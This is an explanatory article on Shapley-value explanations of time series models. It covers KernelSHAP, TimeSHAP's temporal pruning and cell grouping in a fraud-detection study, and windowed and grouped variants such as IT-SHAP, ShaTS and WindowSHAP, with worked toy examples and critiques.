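# Shapley-value explanations of time series models: TimeSHAP and related methods

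## What is a Shapley attribution for a prediction made from a sequence?

Shapley-value explanations divide a model's prediction among the parts of its input. When the input is a time series, the parts may be variables, time steps, stretches of time or single readings. Each part receives a number, its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction, which it makes when every part is absent. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule for dividing in the early 1950s, as part of cooperative game theory, to share out what a group of players gains by cooperating. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the machine-learning versions of the idea into a common framework and named it SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

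### Windows, scores and forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. A model that predicts from one usually uses a limited stretch of the past, called the input window, which is easiest to picture as a table. Each row is a feature, or one variable followed through the window, and each column is a time step, with all the values from one moment. A cell is the value of one feature at one time step, and a segment is a run of neighbouring columns. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jena climate dataset with a window of 14 features over 24 hours, so the table has 336 cells.

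Some models score or classify a sequence. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) explains a bank's model that reads a customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings, and returns a score for how likely it is that someone has taken over the account. Each column of that table is an event rather than an hour. Other models forecast, such as the Jena models, which read one day of weather and return the temperature for each of the next 24 hours. Those 24 hours are the forecast's horizon.

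Deep neural networks are common in both tasks, and *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) observes that their developers have tended to put performance ahead of transparency. The bank's explainer might also have access to the model only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions. The model is then a black box, and the explainer can learn what a part of the input does only by changing that part and querying the model again.

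### Sharing out a score

Shapley's rule divides a payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the window, and for now we treat each time step as one player. A coalition S is a set of players kept in the window while the others are absent. Its payoff, written v(S), is usually the model's prediction when only S is present.

Most models cannot accept a table with arbitrary patterns of missing values, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so an explainer typically replaces the absent parts with reference values, called the background. A common background is each feature's average in the training data. The payoff with no players is then the model's output for a table containing only background values, and the payoff with every player is the actual prediction.

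Adding a player to a coalition changes the payoff by some amount, which game theorists call the player's marginal contribution. The trouble is that this amount depends on which players are already there. Shapley's answer was to average. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

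φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials look forbidding but they only count orders. Line the players up at random and add them one by one. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those before, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and n! orders altogether.

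A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose a window has three time steps with one value each, x1, x2 and x3, and the model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2·x3 + 0.6·x1·x3.

Step 3 is the latest. It matters a little by itself and a lot in combination with step 1, rather as a large transfer looks worse after a recent password change. Step 2 does nothing. All three inputs equal 1 and the background is 0, so the score is 0.9, the reference prediction is 0.1, and there is 0.8 to explain. Three players can arrive in six orders:

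| Order of arrival | Change from step 1 | Change from step 2 | Change from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0** | **0.5** |

Whichever of steps 1 and 3 is added second is credited with the 0.6 that they produce together. Each is added second in half the orders, so each averages 0.3 from this joint effect. Step 3 is also credited with the 0.2 it produces alone, for a total of 0.5.

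### Why this average and not another

The case for the Shapley value rests on four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the payoff with every player present minus the payoff with none. Symmetry means that two players that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same attribution. The dummy property means that a player that never changes the payoff receives zero. Additivity means that if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, a player's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

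Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, and the toy model illustrates most of the proof. Its score above the reference is the sum of two all-or-nothing terms, 0.2 if step 3 is present and 0.6 if steps 1 and 3 are both present. For the second term, the dummy property means step 2 gets zero, and symmetry and efficiency together require an equal split between steps 1 and 3. By additivity, each step's attribution is the sum of its shares of the two terms. Any payoff function is a sum of such all-or-nothing terms, with positive or negative amounts, so the four properties determine the attributions uniquely.

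Efficiency is much of what distinguishes the Shapley value from other attribution methods. An obvious method that takes less computation is to remove each time step on its own from the full window and record how far the score falls. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that this method also satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity. But in the toy model it gives 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4 when there is only 0.8 to explain. Removing either step 1 or step 3 eliminates their joint effect, so the method attributes the whole effect to each of them. Adding single steps to an empty window gives 0, 0 and 0.2, which add up to too little because the joint effect never appears.

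Removing one step at a time can also assign too little credit. Suppose a score is 1 if either of two neighbouring readings is high and 0 otherwise, and both readings are high. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both receive zero, although together they account for the entire score. The Shapley value gives each a half. Covert and colleagues describe the same failure for groups of correlated inputs. It matters a good deal for time series, where consecutive readings are often nearly identical.

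Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value slightly differently. They consider additive explanations, which are linear in the presence or absence of each input, and impose three conditions. The explanation must match the prediction, absent inputs must receive nothing, and an input's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every coalition. Again, only the Shapley value meets all three. They conclude that any additive method not based on it must violate the first or third condition.

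### What happens if the history stays fixed

Recurrent neural networks, a standard design for sequences, process time steps in order and carry a summary of the past forward in a vector called the hidden state. An explainer built for ordinary tables perturbs only the current input and leaves the hidden state unchanged, so earlier time steps are left out of the Shapley game and receive no attribution. Bento and colleagues cite earlier work that explained a model of deaths in intensive care this way.

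In the toy model, that means holding steps 1 and 2 at their actual values and making step 3 the only player. Removing step 3 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so it receives all of the credit, 0.8. Step 1 receives nothing, even though the score would have been 0.3 without it. The calculation is correct and satisfies efficiency, but it measures only what the latest input adds given this particular history, which doesn't fully explain why the whole sequence scored 0.9. When Bento and colleagues perturbed the whole sequence for their fraud model, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, compared with the 100% it would have received if they had explained the current input alone.

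### KernelSHAP

Three players form eight coalitions, and n players form 2^n. Each coalition requires at least one query to the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 players, or about a million coalitions. The median customer history in the fraud data has about 139 events, which is well above that limit if each event is a player.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, estimates the values from a sample by treating the problem as a regression:

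1. Draw a manageable number of coalitions at random. Bento and colleagues used up to 32,000.
2. For each one, build the window with the absent players at their background values, query the model and record the payoff.
3. Fit a linear model, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, to the payoffs, where zᵢ is 1 if player i is in the coalition and 0 if not.
4. Take the coefficients φ₁ to φₙ as the attributions.

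An ordinary regression would not return Shapley values. The coalitions need particular weights, and the weight of a coalition S is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights favour coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten players, a coalition of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a seventieth of that. For the empty and the full coalition the formula gives infinity. In practice this means that the fit must pass exactly through those two points: φ₀ equals the reference prediction, and the other coefficients sum to the gap between prediction and reference. Efficiency therefore holds however small the sample. An explainer can apply the weights in the regression or, as Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe it, by drawing coalitions with probabilities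 in proportion to them.

Lundberg and Lee proved that if every coalition goes into the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the toy model, which has three players, the six coalitions between empty and full all have weight 1/3, and the best fit with coefficients that sum to 0.8 is 0.3, 0 and 0.5, which are the Shapley values. The fit is poor, though. For step 1 alone, the linear model gives 0.4 while the real model gives 0.1, and it misses three more of the six coalitions by the same 0.3, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce a product like x1·x3. The coefficients therefore summarise how the model behaves across coalitions, but they don't reliably predict its output for a single coalition.

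Attributions vary from run to run when they are estimated from a sample of coalitions instead of the full set. Covert and Lee repeated KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction of a census-income model and found that almost all of the error was this random variation rather than systematic bias. They reduced this variation by pairing every sampled coalition with its complement, the players it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps and gives an example in which 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates on average. The number of samples a real sequence needs depends on the model and the number of players, so Covert and Lee also developed a way to estimate the uncertainty during sampling, which the original KernelSHAP did not offer.

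A second sampling method needs no regression. It starts from pure background, restores the players one at a time in random order and records each change in the payoff. In TempShap, Zhao and colleagues do this with single cells as the players, which takes 337 queries for each pass through a Jena window, and they run every order both forwards and backwards. If a payoff contains no interactions among three or more players, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. This is true of the toy model, where the first and last rows of the table of orders average to 0.3, 0 and 0.5.

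### Players, removal rule and payoff

Shapley's theorem determines how to divide a payoff among players, but not how to choose the payoff or the players. Sarpong and Commey state the consequence: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Covert and colleagues sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they study, and how they summarise the results. Using Shapley values settles how to summarise the results, but explaining a prediction from a time series still requires choosing the players, the removal rule and the payoff.

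Any set of blocks that covers the table without overlap can serve as the players. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, compare the usual designs and add one of their own, in which a player is a group of related features over a segment. For the Jena window the basic options look like this:

| Player | Number of players | Coalitions | What one attribution covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 14 | 16,384 | one variable through all 24 hours |
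| Time step | 24 | about 17 million | all 14 variables at one hour |
| Six-hour segment | 4 | 16 | all 14 variables for a quarter of the day |
| Cell | 336 | about 10¹⁰¹ | one variable at one hour |

Using cells as players shows both which variable mattered and when, while using features or time steps shows only one of these. However, Shapley values for cells take too much computation to calculate exactly. Kim and Park also object that cells split the credit for a joint pattern into so many small numbers that readers can no longer see the pattern.

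Adding up the Shapley values of cells does not, in general, give the values for larger groups of cells. Zhao and colleagues point out that summing cell values over time does not give the values from a game with features as players, because that game always adds or removes all of a feature's cells together. Suppose a score is the product of three cells, one from feature A and two from feature B, all equal to 1 with a background of 0. With cells as players, each gets a third, so B's total is two thirds. With features as players, A and B get a half each. Both results for B are correct Shapley values, but for different choices of players.

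The removal rule defines what it means for part of the input to be absent. An explainer may replace the part with a constant, replace it with sampled values, or leave it out if the model can handle missing inputs. Sampled values may also come from a generator that takes the remaining input into account, as in *GRAIL* (2026). If the replacement is a constant, the attributions depend on its value. In the toy model, changing the background of step 1 from 0 to 1 changes the attributions from 0.3, 0 and 0.5 to 0, 0 and 0.8. As in the frozen-history result, a step whose background equals its actual value gets zero attribution, because removing it never changes the prediction.

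The payoff is usually the prediction itself. A forecast over several future steps has a separate set of attributions for each step, unless the explainer first merges the predictions into one number. Instead of the prediction, TempShap uses the negative squared error as the payoff, so a positive attribution means that keeping a cell made the forecast more accurate. The same input can have attributions with opposite signs under the two payoffs. If the true value in the toy model turned out to be 0.3, step 1 would have an attribution of +0.3 for the score and −0.18 for the accuracy, because it pushed the score up to 0.9, above the true value. An explainer can calculate the accuracy attribution only after the true value is known.

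## How does TimeSHAP credit features, events and single values?

TimeSHAP is KernelSHAP with a particular choice of players and a particular rule for removing them. Bento and colleagues developed it at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, to work with many clients' models. The players can be features, events or groups of cells, and each choice defines a separate Shapley game with its own attributions.

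The TimeSHAP paper also discusses a simpler design, which treats the recurrent model's hidden state as one more feature of the current event. The explainer would then switch the whole history on or off at once and give it a single score. This improves on freezing the history, but an analyst still couldn't tell which of a hundred or more past events mattered. TimeSHAP therefore perturbs the sequence itself.

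### Switching off rows and columns

The explainer works with two tables of the same size. X is the actual input window. B is the background, and all its columns are identical: each contains the average of every feature in the training data. A perturbed window takes some rows or columns from X and the rest from B. In matrix form,

features: h(z) = D·X + (I − D)·B

events: h(z) = X·D + B·(I − D)

where z is a list of ones and zeros for the players that are present and absent, D is a square matrix with z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by D on the left selects rows, and multiplying on the right selects columns. Nothing else in the implementation differs between explaining features and explaining events.

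Suppose a window contains three payments of 20, 30 and 900, made 40, 24 and 1 hours after the previous event, and the training averages are 50 for the amount and 20 for the hours. Switching off the second event replaces its values with these averages, so the amounts become 20, 50 and 900 and the hours become 40, 20 and 1. Switching off the amount feature changes all three amounts to 50 and leaves the hours alone. In both cases, the model still reads three events.

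Both games produce B when every player is absent and X when every player is present. The feature attributions therefore have the same sum as the event attributions, which is the actual score minus the score for an all-average sequence. But we can't combine the two sets to get attributions for single cells. If the third event and the amount feature both have large attributions, the payment of 900 may explain both, or the third event may matter because of its timing and the amount feature because of the two earlier payments.

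### Merging the distant past

A fraud model has a fixed number of features, but a customer's history can run to thousands of events, and the number of coalitions doubles with each one. Bento and colleagues deal with this by finding an old stretch of history that barely affects the score and treating it as one player. They call the procedure temporal coalition pruning, although the old events stay in the sequence. It works as follows:

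1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, so that the older block contains everything else.
2. Treat the two blocks as the only players and calculate their exact Shapley values. This takes four coalitions: neither block, the older one, the newer one, and both.
3. If the older block's value, ignoring its sign, is below a tolerance η, stop and merge that block into one player.
4. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat. If no split qualifies, merge nothing.

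Two players can arrive in only two orders, so the older block's value is

w = ½ [v(older) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(newer)]

The payoffs for "neither" and "both" are the same at every split, so a sequence of n events needs at most 2n different queries, which is fewer than 300 for the median customer history in the fraud data. Merging i events into one then reduces the number of coalitions in the event game by a factor of 2^(i−1).

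We can try this on the earlier toy model, score = 0.1 + 0.2·x3 + 0.6·x1·x3. With the split just before step 3, the payoffs are 0.1 for neither block, 0.1 for the older one, 0.3 for the newer one and 0.9 for both, so the older block's value is 0.3. Its value is still 0.3 when the split moves back to just after step 1, so the algorithm merges nothing, and step 2 remains a separate player even though it has no effect. Since merging always starts from the oldest event, one important early event can keep everything after it separate, which takes more computation but doesn't harm the explanation.

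Merging too much is more worrying. Bento and colleagues argue that usually only a few events in a long history are relevant, and that recurrent models seldom retain information from the distant past. But the tolerance applies to the older block as a whole, and a block can have a value near zero because its events cancel out. Here is a made-up example, which does not come from their study:

score = 0.4 + 0.2·x1 − 0.2·x2 + 0.3·x3

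Event 1 might be a login from an unfamiliar device, which raises the score, and event 2 a successful security check, which lowers it by the same amount. All inputs are 1 and the background is 0, so the score is 0.7 and the Shapley values of the three events are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. The first split puts events 1 and 2 in the older block. Adding this block leaves the score at 0.4 if the window is empty and at 0.7 if it already contains event 3. The block's Shapley value is therefore exactly zero, so the algorithm merges the two events immediately, whatever the tolerance. The explanation then gives 0.3 to the latest event and nothing to the rest of the history, even though the score would have been 0.5 without event 1 and 0.9 without event 2.

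Continuing past the first split that qualifies would catch this case. At the next split, the older block contains only event 1 and has a value of 0.2. When a score is a sum of separate event effects, as it is here, each event's attribution is the difference between two neighbouring older-block values. So if every older block stays within η, no single event can exceed 2η. Interactions between events remove that guarantee, but the check would still be worth running, since it needs only a few hundred queries. The published algorithm stops at the first split that qualifies, though Bento and colleagues did plot the older block's value beyond that point for two customers, and it fell steeply as the split moved back.

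### From 600 cells to 13 groups

There are too many cells to treat each one as a player, so TimeSHAP estimates individual values for only some of them and groups the others together. It first prunes the history, then runs the feature game and the event game, and marks as relevant any feature or event whose attribution exceeds a threshold θ in absolute value. A cell becomes its own player only if both its feature and its event are relevant.

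Bento and colleagues illustrate the grouping with a hypothetical window of 60 events and 10 features. Pruning merges the first 53 events. Of the seven that remain, two are relevant, as are three of the features. This produces the following players:

| Players | Number | Cells in each |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature at a relevant event | 6 | 1 |
| The other features of a relevant event | 2 | 7 |
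| The other unpruned events of a relevant feature | 3 | 5 |
| All pruned events | 1 | 530 |
| Everything else | 1 | 35 |

In general, f relevant features and e relevant events give f·e + f + e + 2 groups, which here is 6 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13. Thirteen groups form 8,192 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. A third relevant event would make 17 groups and 131,072 coalitions. That exceeds the limit of 32,000 that Bento and colleagues set, so the explainer would have to go back to sampling.

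The grouping relies on the postulate that the most important cells lie where relevant rows and columns cross. Like pruning, this can fail when effects cancel. If one cell in an event raises the score and another lowers it equally, the event's attribution may be close to zero, and neither cell will be a separate player. The leftover groups offer some protection, since a large attribution for "the other events of this feature" is a sign that the explainer has missed something. Zhao and colleagues avoid the postulate by estimating every cell's value without grouping.

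### The account-takeover study

Bento and colleagues explained a fraud-detection model with a layer that turns categories into vectors, followed by a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, and a classifier. On the test data, the model caught 79.9% of frauds (its recall) and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases. On the validation data, it caught 84.3% of frauds at a false positive rate of 1%. The dataset contains about 20 million events. Roughly 70% are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are "enrollments", such as a password change or a login on a new device. The model scores only the transactions.

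They explained only sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, so the results don't show how it clears an honest customer or misses a thief. They set the tolerance η to 0.025 and the cell threshold θ to 0.1, and they sampled up to 32,000 coalitions, having found that more samples added a lot of computation without much reducing the variation between runs. To choose the tolerance, they pruned 1,000 randomly selected sequences at several settings:

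| Tolerance η | Median length | Mean length | Longest | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 182.1 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 69.0 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 50.0 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 32.9 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 19.7 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

At the chosen tolerance, the median sequence length falls to a tenth of its original value, counting each merged block as one event. Most sequences become short enough to evaluate every coalition, but some hardly shrink, and the longest still has 1,130 events to explain.

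The last column shows that attributions can vary widely between runs. Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times at each setting and divided the standard deviation of the attributions by their mean. A result of 0.98 means that the spread between runs was about as large as the attributions themselves. The ratio probably overstates the problem, because it becomes very large for attributions near zero, and older events tend to have those. Sequences short enough for exact calculation shouldn't vary at all, so most of the instability is probably in the other 42%. Still, an analyst who runs TimeSHAP once on a long history can't tell how much the attributions would change on a second run. A higher tolerance reduces the variation without necessarily making the explanation more accurate, as in the made-up example above, where the merged block would receive zero on every run.

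Across the flagged sequences, the latest transaction had an average attribution of 0.28, which is the 41% share mentioned earlier. The four events before it averaged between 0.03 and 0.13. The event just before the transaction averaged 0.06, less than its neighbours, because it was often a routine login. The average was close to zero for events more than five places back, but a significant number of sequences had large attributions for events between 5 and 20 places back. A rule that always kept the last five events would have left these out.

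Two cases show how much the pattern can vary. In sequence A, the model gave a score of 0.57 to a history of 47 events, and pruning merged the oldest 36. The current transaction received 0.36 and another transaction four events earlier received 0.17, while the three logins between them received almost nothing. In a table of more than 2,000 cells, the single cell for the current transaction's amount, which was unusually large, received 0.21. Another important feature described the customer's IP address. Its value looked unremarkable because it was common in the data, but Bento and colleagues found that the address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which their fraud experts considered suspicious.

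Sequence B had 286 events and a score of 0.84. The current transaction received an attribution of just 0.001, so the score came almost entirely from earlier events. The largest attribution, 0.48, went to a change of account settings four events earlier. A login (0.049) and two transactions (0.089 and 0.24) followed it. Changing the settings, logging in and then moving money is a pattern that fraud analysts know well.

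The cell attributions for sequence B are harder to interpret. The largest, 0.274, is for the transaction type at the change of settings. But that feature applies only to transactions, so the cell presumably contains a code for "not applicable". If so, the attribution may reflect little more than the fact that this event was not a transaction, which the separate event-type feature also records.

### The client's age

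The client's age had the third-largest average attribution, at 0.090, behind transaction type (0.29) and event type (0.092). This led Bento and colleagues to suspect discrimination, but they point out that older clients are also more often victims of fraud, so a model could use age and still estimate the risk correctly. The attribution can't be used to tell which is happening, because it measures how much age moved the score, not whether the score was correct. Bento and colleagues then ran a bias audit and found a higher false positive rate for older clients, though they don't give the size of the difference.

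It seems sensible to treat an attribution as a reason to investigate and to look for evidence elsewhere. A small attribution for age would not have ruled out a problem with the model, though, since other features can carry much of the same information.

The feature attributions also revealed a simpler problem. Two features received exactly zero in every sequence because each had only one value in the raw data, so its background value equalled its actual value. These features were also useless to the model, which is worth knowing when debugging it.

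### Comparisons with other explainers

Bento and colleagues support TimeSHAP's attributions mainly by showing that they match what fraud analysts look for. This match makes the explanations plausible, but it's weak evidence that they describe the model correctly, because an explainer could highlight the events experts expect even if the model relied on something else. The study doesn't test TimeSHAP on a model whose correct attributions are known, and it doesn't run any other explainer on the same predictions.

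Kim and Park later compared TimeSHAP with five other Shapley explainers, including their own, on a recurrent model for each of four datasets covering phone motion sensors, an electricity transformer, heart recordings and a stock index. They removed the values with the highest attributions first and measured how much the model's error grew. Kim and Park's own method ranked first on all four datasets, while TimeSHAP ranked between third and fifth of the six. TimeSHAP beat KernelSHAP with single cells as players on every dataset.

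Kim and Park also planted patterns in artificial data and measured how well each explainer recovered the right cells, on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. TimeSHAP scored 0.081, KernelSHAP 0.080 and their own method 0.403. I put little weight on that gap. Kim and Park warn that the patterns have the same shape as their method's players. They also tested TimeSHAP with events as players and spread each event's attribution evenly over all its features. If a pattern involves only a few features, this must give a poor overlap even when the timing is right.

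TimeSHAP was also the slowest of the six in their runtime test, at 2.0 seconds per explanation with the largest query budget, while the others took less than 0.8 seconds. Another approach does most of the computation in advance, during training. Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, trained a transformer to output estimated Shapley values along with its prediction. On four sensor datasets, TimeSHAP took between 3.5 and 4.7 times as long as this transformer to produce explanations, and the two methods' faithfulness scores differed by at most 0.04. Because the training uses the same kind of masked input as TimeSHAP, the comparison is better evidence of the difference in speed than of whether either method is right.

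### A prediction at every time step

The fraud model gives one score for a sequence, but a hospital may want a new risk estimate every day. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues extended TimeSHAP to this setting in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), naming their method IT-SHAP (irregular time SHAP). Their data cover 3,502 intensive care patients at a hospital near Madrid, 548 of whom had at least one culture of bacteria resistant to several drugs. A GRU estimates the risk of such an infection for each day of the stay, up to 14 days.

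IT-SHAP explains each daily prediction separately. For the day 5 prediction, the players are days 1 to 5, and the explainer replaces whole days with background values, as in TimeSHAP's event game. A 14-day stay therefore needs 14 games, producing 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 attributions. Because patients stay for different lengths of time and have missing readings, the method multiplies the input by a mask that is 1 where a reading exists and 0 where it does not.

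The mask applies to the actual values but not to the background. As written, the formula therefore replaces a missing reading with zero when its day is present and with an average when its day is absent. Unless that average is zero, the missing reading can still contribute to the day's attribution.

Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues also present heat maps that don't match their method. Switching off whole days gives one number per day, but the heat maps show a value for every feature on every day. Such values would require a game with cells as players, which the formula doesn't define, so it's hard to say exactly what the numbers in the heat maps measure.

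In those maps, earlier cultures of not-yet-resistant *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* in the first days of a stay pushed the prediction towards a resistant infection. Cultures of less dangerous germs pushed it the other way. The team compared IT-SHAP with the weights from an attention layer inside the model and with conditional mutual information, a statistical measure of dependence that needs no model. After interpreting the results with a specialist clinician, they concluded that the attention weights were more detailed and closer to clinical knowledge. As in the fraud study, they had no test with a known answer.

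### The software

Bento and colleagues distribute TimeSHAP as a free Python package, which computes feature, event and cell attributions for single sequences and summarises feature and event attributions across many sequences. The latest release, version 1.0.5, dates from 20 November 2026. The package works with Python 3.10 to 3.14 and has had about 49,000 downloads, including automated ones.

The user supplies a function that accepts a batch of sequences and returns one score for each. The function may also return the model's hidden state, which the documentation strongly recommends because it makes the explainer much faster. The speedup presumably comes from the merged block of older events having only two versions, actual and background, so the model can process each version once and continue from the stored state. If the model is behind an interface that returns only scores, the explainer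 has to send it the full sequence for every coalition. Because the function returns one score per sequence, explaining a 24-hour temperature forecast hour by hour means running TimeSHAP 24 times.

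## How should a series be divided into sub-sequences?

TimeSHAP merges old events only when they barely affect the score. Many other methods divide the whole window into segments and treat each segment as a player. The most obvious reason is to reduce computation. A single variable with 120 hourly readings has about 10³⁶ coalitions if each hour is a player, but only 4,096 if each player is a ten-hour segment.

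The other reason is that a single reading seldom means much. A heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG) spans many samples, and replacing one of them leaves its shape recognisable, so the model's score hardly changes. The attributions then become small and scattered. Ten readings that can stand in for one another would each get a tenth of the credit, while a segment covering all ten would get the full amount. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) gives this spreading of credit among dependent readings as a main reason for using windows of time as players.

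### A segment's value is not the sum of its steps' values

The earlier example of a product of three cells also applies to time steps. For the score x1·x2·x3, steps 1 and 2 get 2/3 in total as separate players (1/3 each), but 1/2 when merged into one player.

For any all-or-nothing term, the building block in the proof of Shapley's theorem, we can calculate how merging steps into one segment changes their credit. Suppose the term counts only when k particular steps are all present, and m of them lie in the same segment. As separate players, those m steps together receive m/k of the term. If they are merged and the other steps stay separate, they become one of k − m + 1 players and receive 1/(k − m + 1). For a pattern of ten steps with nine in one segment, merging reduces the nine steps' combined share from 90% to 50%. Uneven segments can therefore shift a lot of credit from long stretches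 to short ones. Equal lengths reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a pattern can still lie mostly in one segment.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat the difference formally. They prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if two conditions hold:

1. The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, so that no interaction crosses a group boundary.
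2. The groups are statistically independent of each other.

The first condition is easiest to understand with a fixed background. If the model is f_A + f_B, where f_A depends only on segment A and f_B only on segment B, additivity lets us attribute f_A separately. The steps in B never change f_A, so they get no credit for it. By efficiency, the Shapley values of the steps in A add up to the value A would get as a single player.

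The second condition matters because Jullum and colleagues fill in missing values with values that are likely given the remaining ones. Keeping a step from segment B changes what the explainer fills in for segment A, so B can receive credit for f_A even though it is not an input to f_A. Neighbouring segments of a time series are rarely independent, and models that combine information across time rarely split into separate functions. A segment's group value will therefore usually differ from the sum of its steps' individual values.

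Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer sums of individual Shapley values, which take longer to compute and are not the Shapley values of the game between groups. With 50 features in five groups, grouping first cuts the number of terms in each Shapley value by a factor of more than 10¹³. Each sum still has a meaning, as the total credit a group's steps receive when each step can be present or absent separately. But a reader who wants to know what a whole stretch of the series contributed should remove and restore it as a whole.

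### Grouping first or adding up later

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) compared the two approaches on a model that detects attacks on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators across six processes. The data include 36 staged cyberattacks. The model is a recurrent network that takes a ten-second window of data and returns the probability of an attack. Encoding the categorical variables gave each window 69 features, and so 690 cells.

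ShaTS (Shapley values for time series) forms its groups before computing any attributions. In this study a player was one of the following:

- all the readings from one second (10 players)
- all ten seconds of readings from one device (44 players, since seven devices never changed and the researchers dropped them)
- all the devices in one process (6 players)

The alternative was to run KernelSHAP with cells as players and then add up the cell values for each second, device or process. Both methods used the same 500 training windows as the background.

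The model detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS gave the highest attribution to an attacked device in 14 of those 21 cases and to an affected process in 19. The summed values did so in 6 and 8 cases, respectively. In one attack on the sensor AIT504, ShaTS assigned that sensor an average of 91.7% of the total attribution. The summed values gave it 17.8%, slightly less than they gave another sensor.

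Grouping may not explain all of this large difference. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 coalitions, or about five per value, while ShaTS used up to 880 coalitions for each of its 44 device values. Some of the scatter in the summed values is therefore probably sampling noise, which more queries would have reduced. This doesn't make ShaTS less useful, since having fewer values to estimate is one of the benefits of grouping, but the study can't separate the effect of summing cell values from the effect of estimating them badly.

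Naming the attacked device is also an imperfect test of an explainer. Attack 1 targeted a valve, but ShaTS gave the highest attribution to a water-level sensor in the same process. If the model recognised the attack from the changing water level, this attribution was correct, even though the study counts it as a miss.

The time savings are clearer. Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained models with windows of 2 to 60 time steps and explained them by device. ShaTS took nearly the same time for all of them, because a longer window makes the 44 players larger without adding new ones. As the windows grew, the cell-based method soon needed more than a second per window, which is too slow for a plant that records new data every second.

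### Fixed, sliding and adaptive windows

ShaTS treats the time axis either as a whole or as single steps. WindowSHAP, which Nayebi and colleagues designed for hospital data, divides it into windows of intermediate length. Each player in WindowSHAP is one variable over one window, and the method offers three ways to choose the windows.

Stationary WindowSHAP cuts every variable into windows of a fixed length, with a shorter one at the end if needed. Nayebi and colleagues report that using ten-hour windows on a 120-hour series took 80% less computing time than KernelSHAP.

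However, fixed boundaries can split a pattern. Suppose a series has four steps and the score is x2·x3. With windows {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each window gets half the credit. Dividing that equally within each window gives every step a quarter, even though steps 1 and 4 don't affect the score. If steps 2 and 3 shared a window, that window would get all the credit.

Sliding WindowSHAP moves a window along the series in small strides. At each position, it treats each variable as two players, the part inside the window and the part outside it. It keeps the Shapley value of the inside part and divides it by the window's length. A time step's final attribution is the average of these results over all the windows that contain it.

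The averaging makes the result depend less on any one boundary, but the attributions no longer have to add up to the right total, because each position is a separate game. For the score x1·x2·x3, a window of two steps has two positions, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The inside value is 1/2 both times, so each step ends up with 1/4, and the total is 3/4 instead of 1. *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) also uses a sliding window to group time steps, and computes exact values for each group.

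Dynamic WindowSHAP chooses the lengths as it goes:

1. Start with each variable's whole series as one window.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of all the current windows.
3. Split every window whose value exceeds a threshold δ in half.
4. Repeat until no window exceeds δ or the number of windows reaches a limit.

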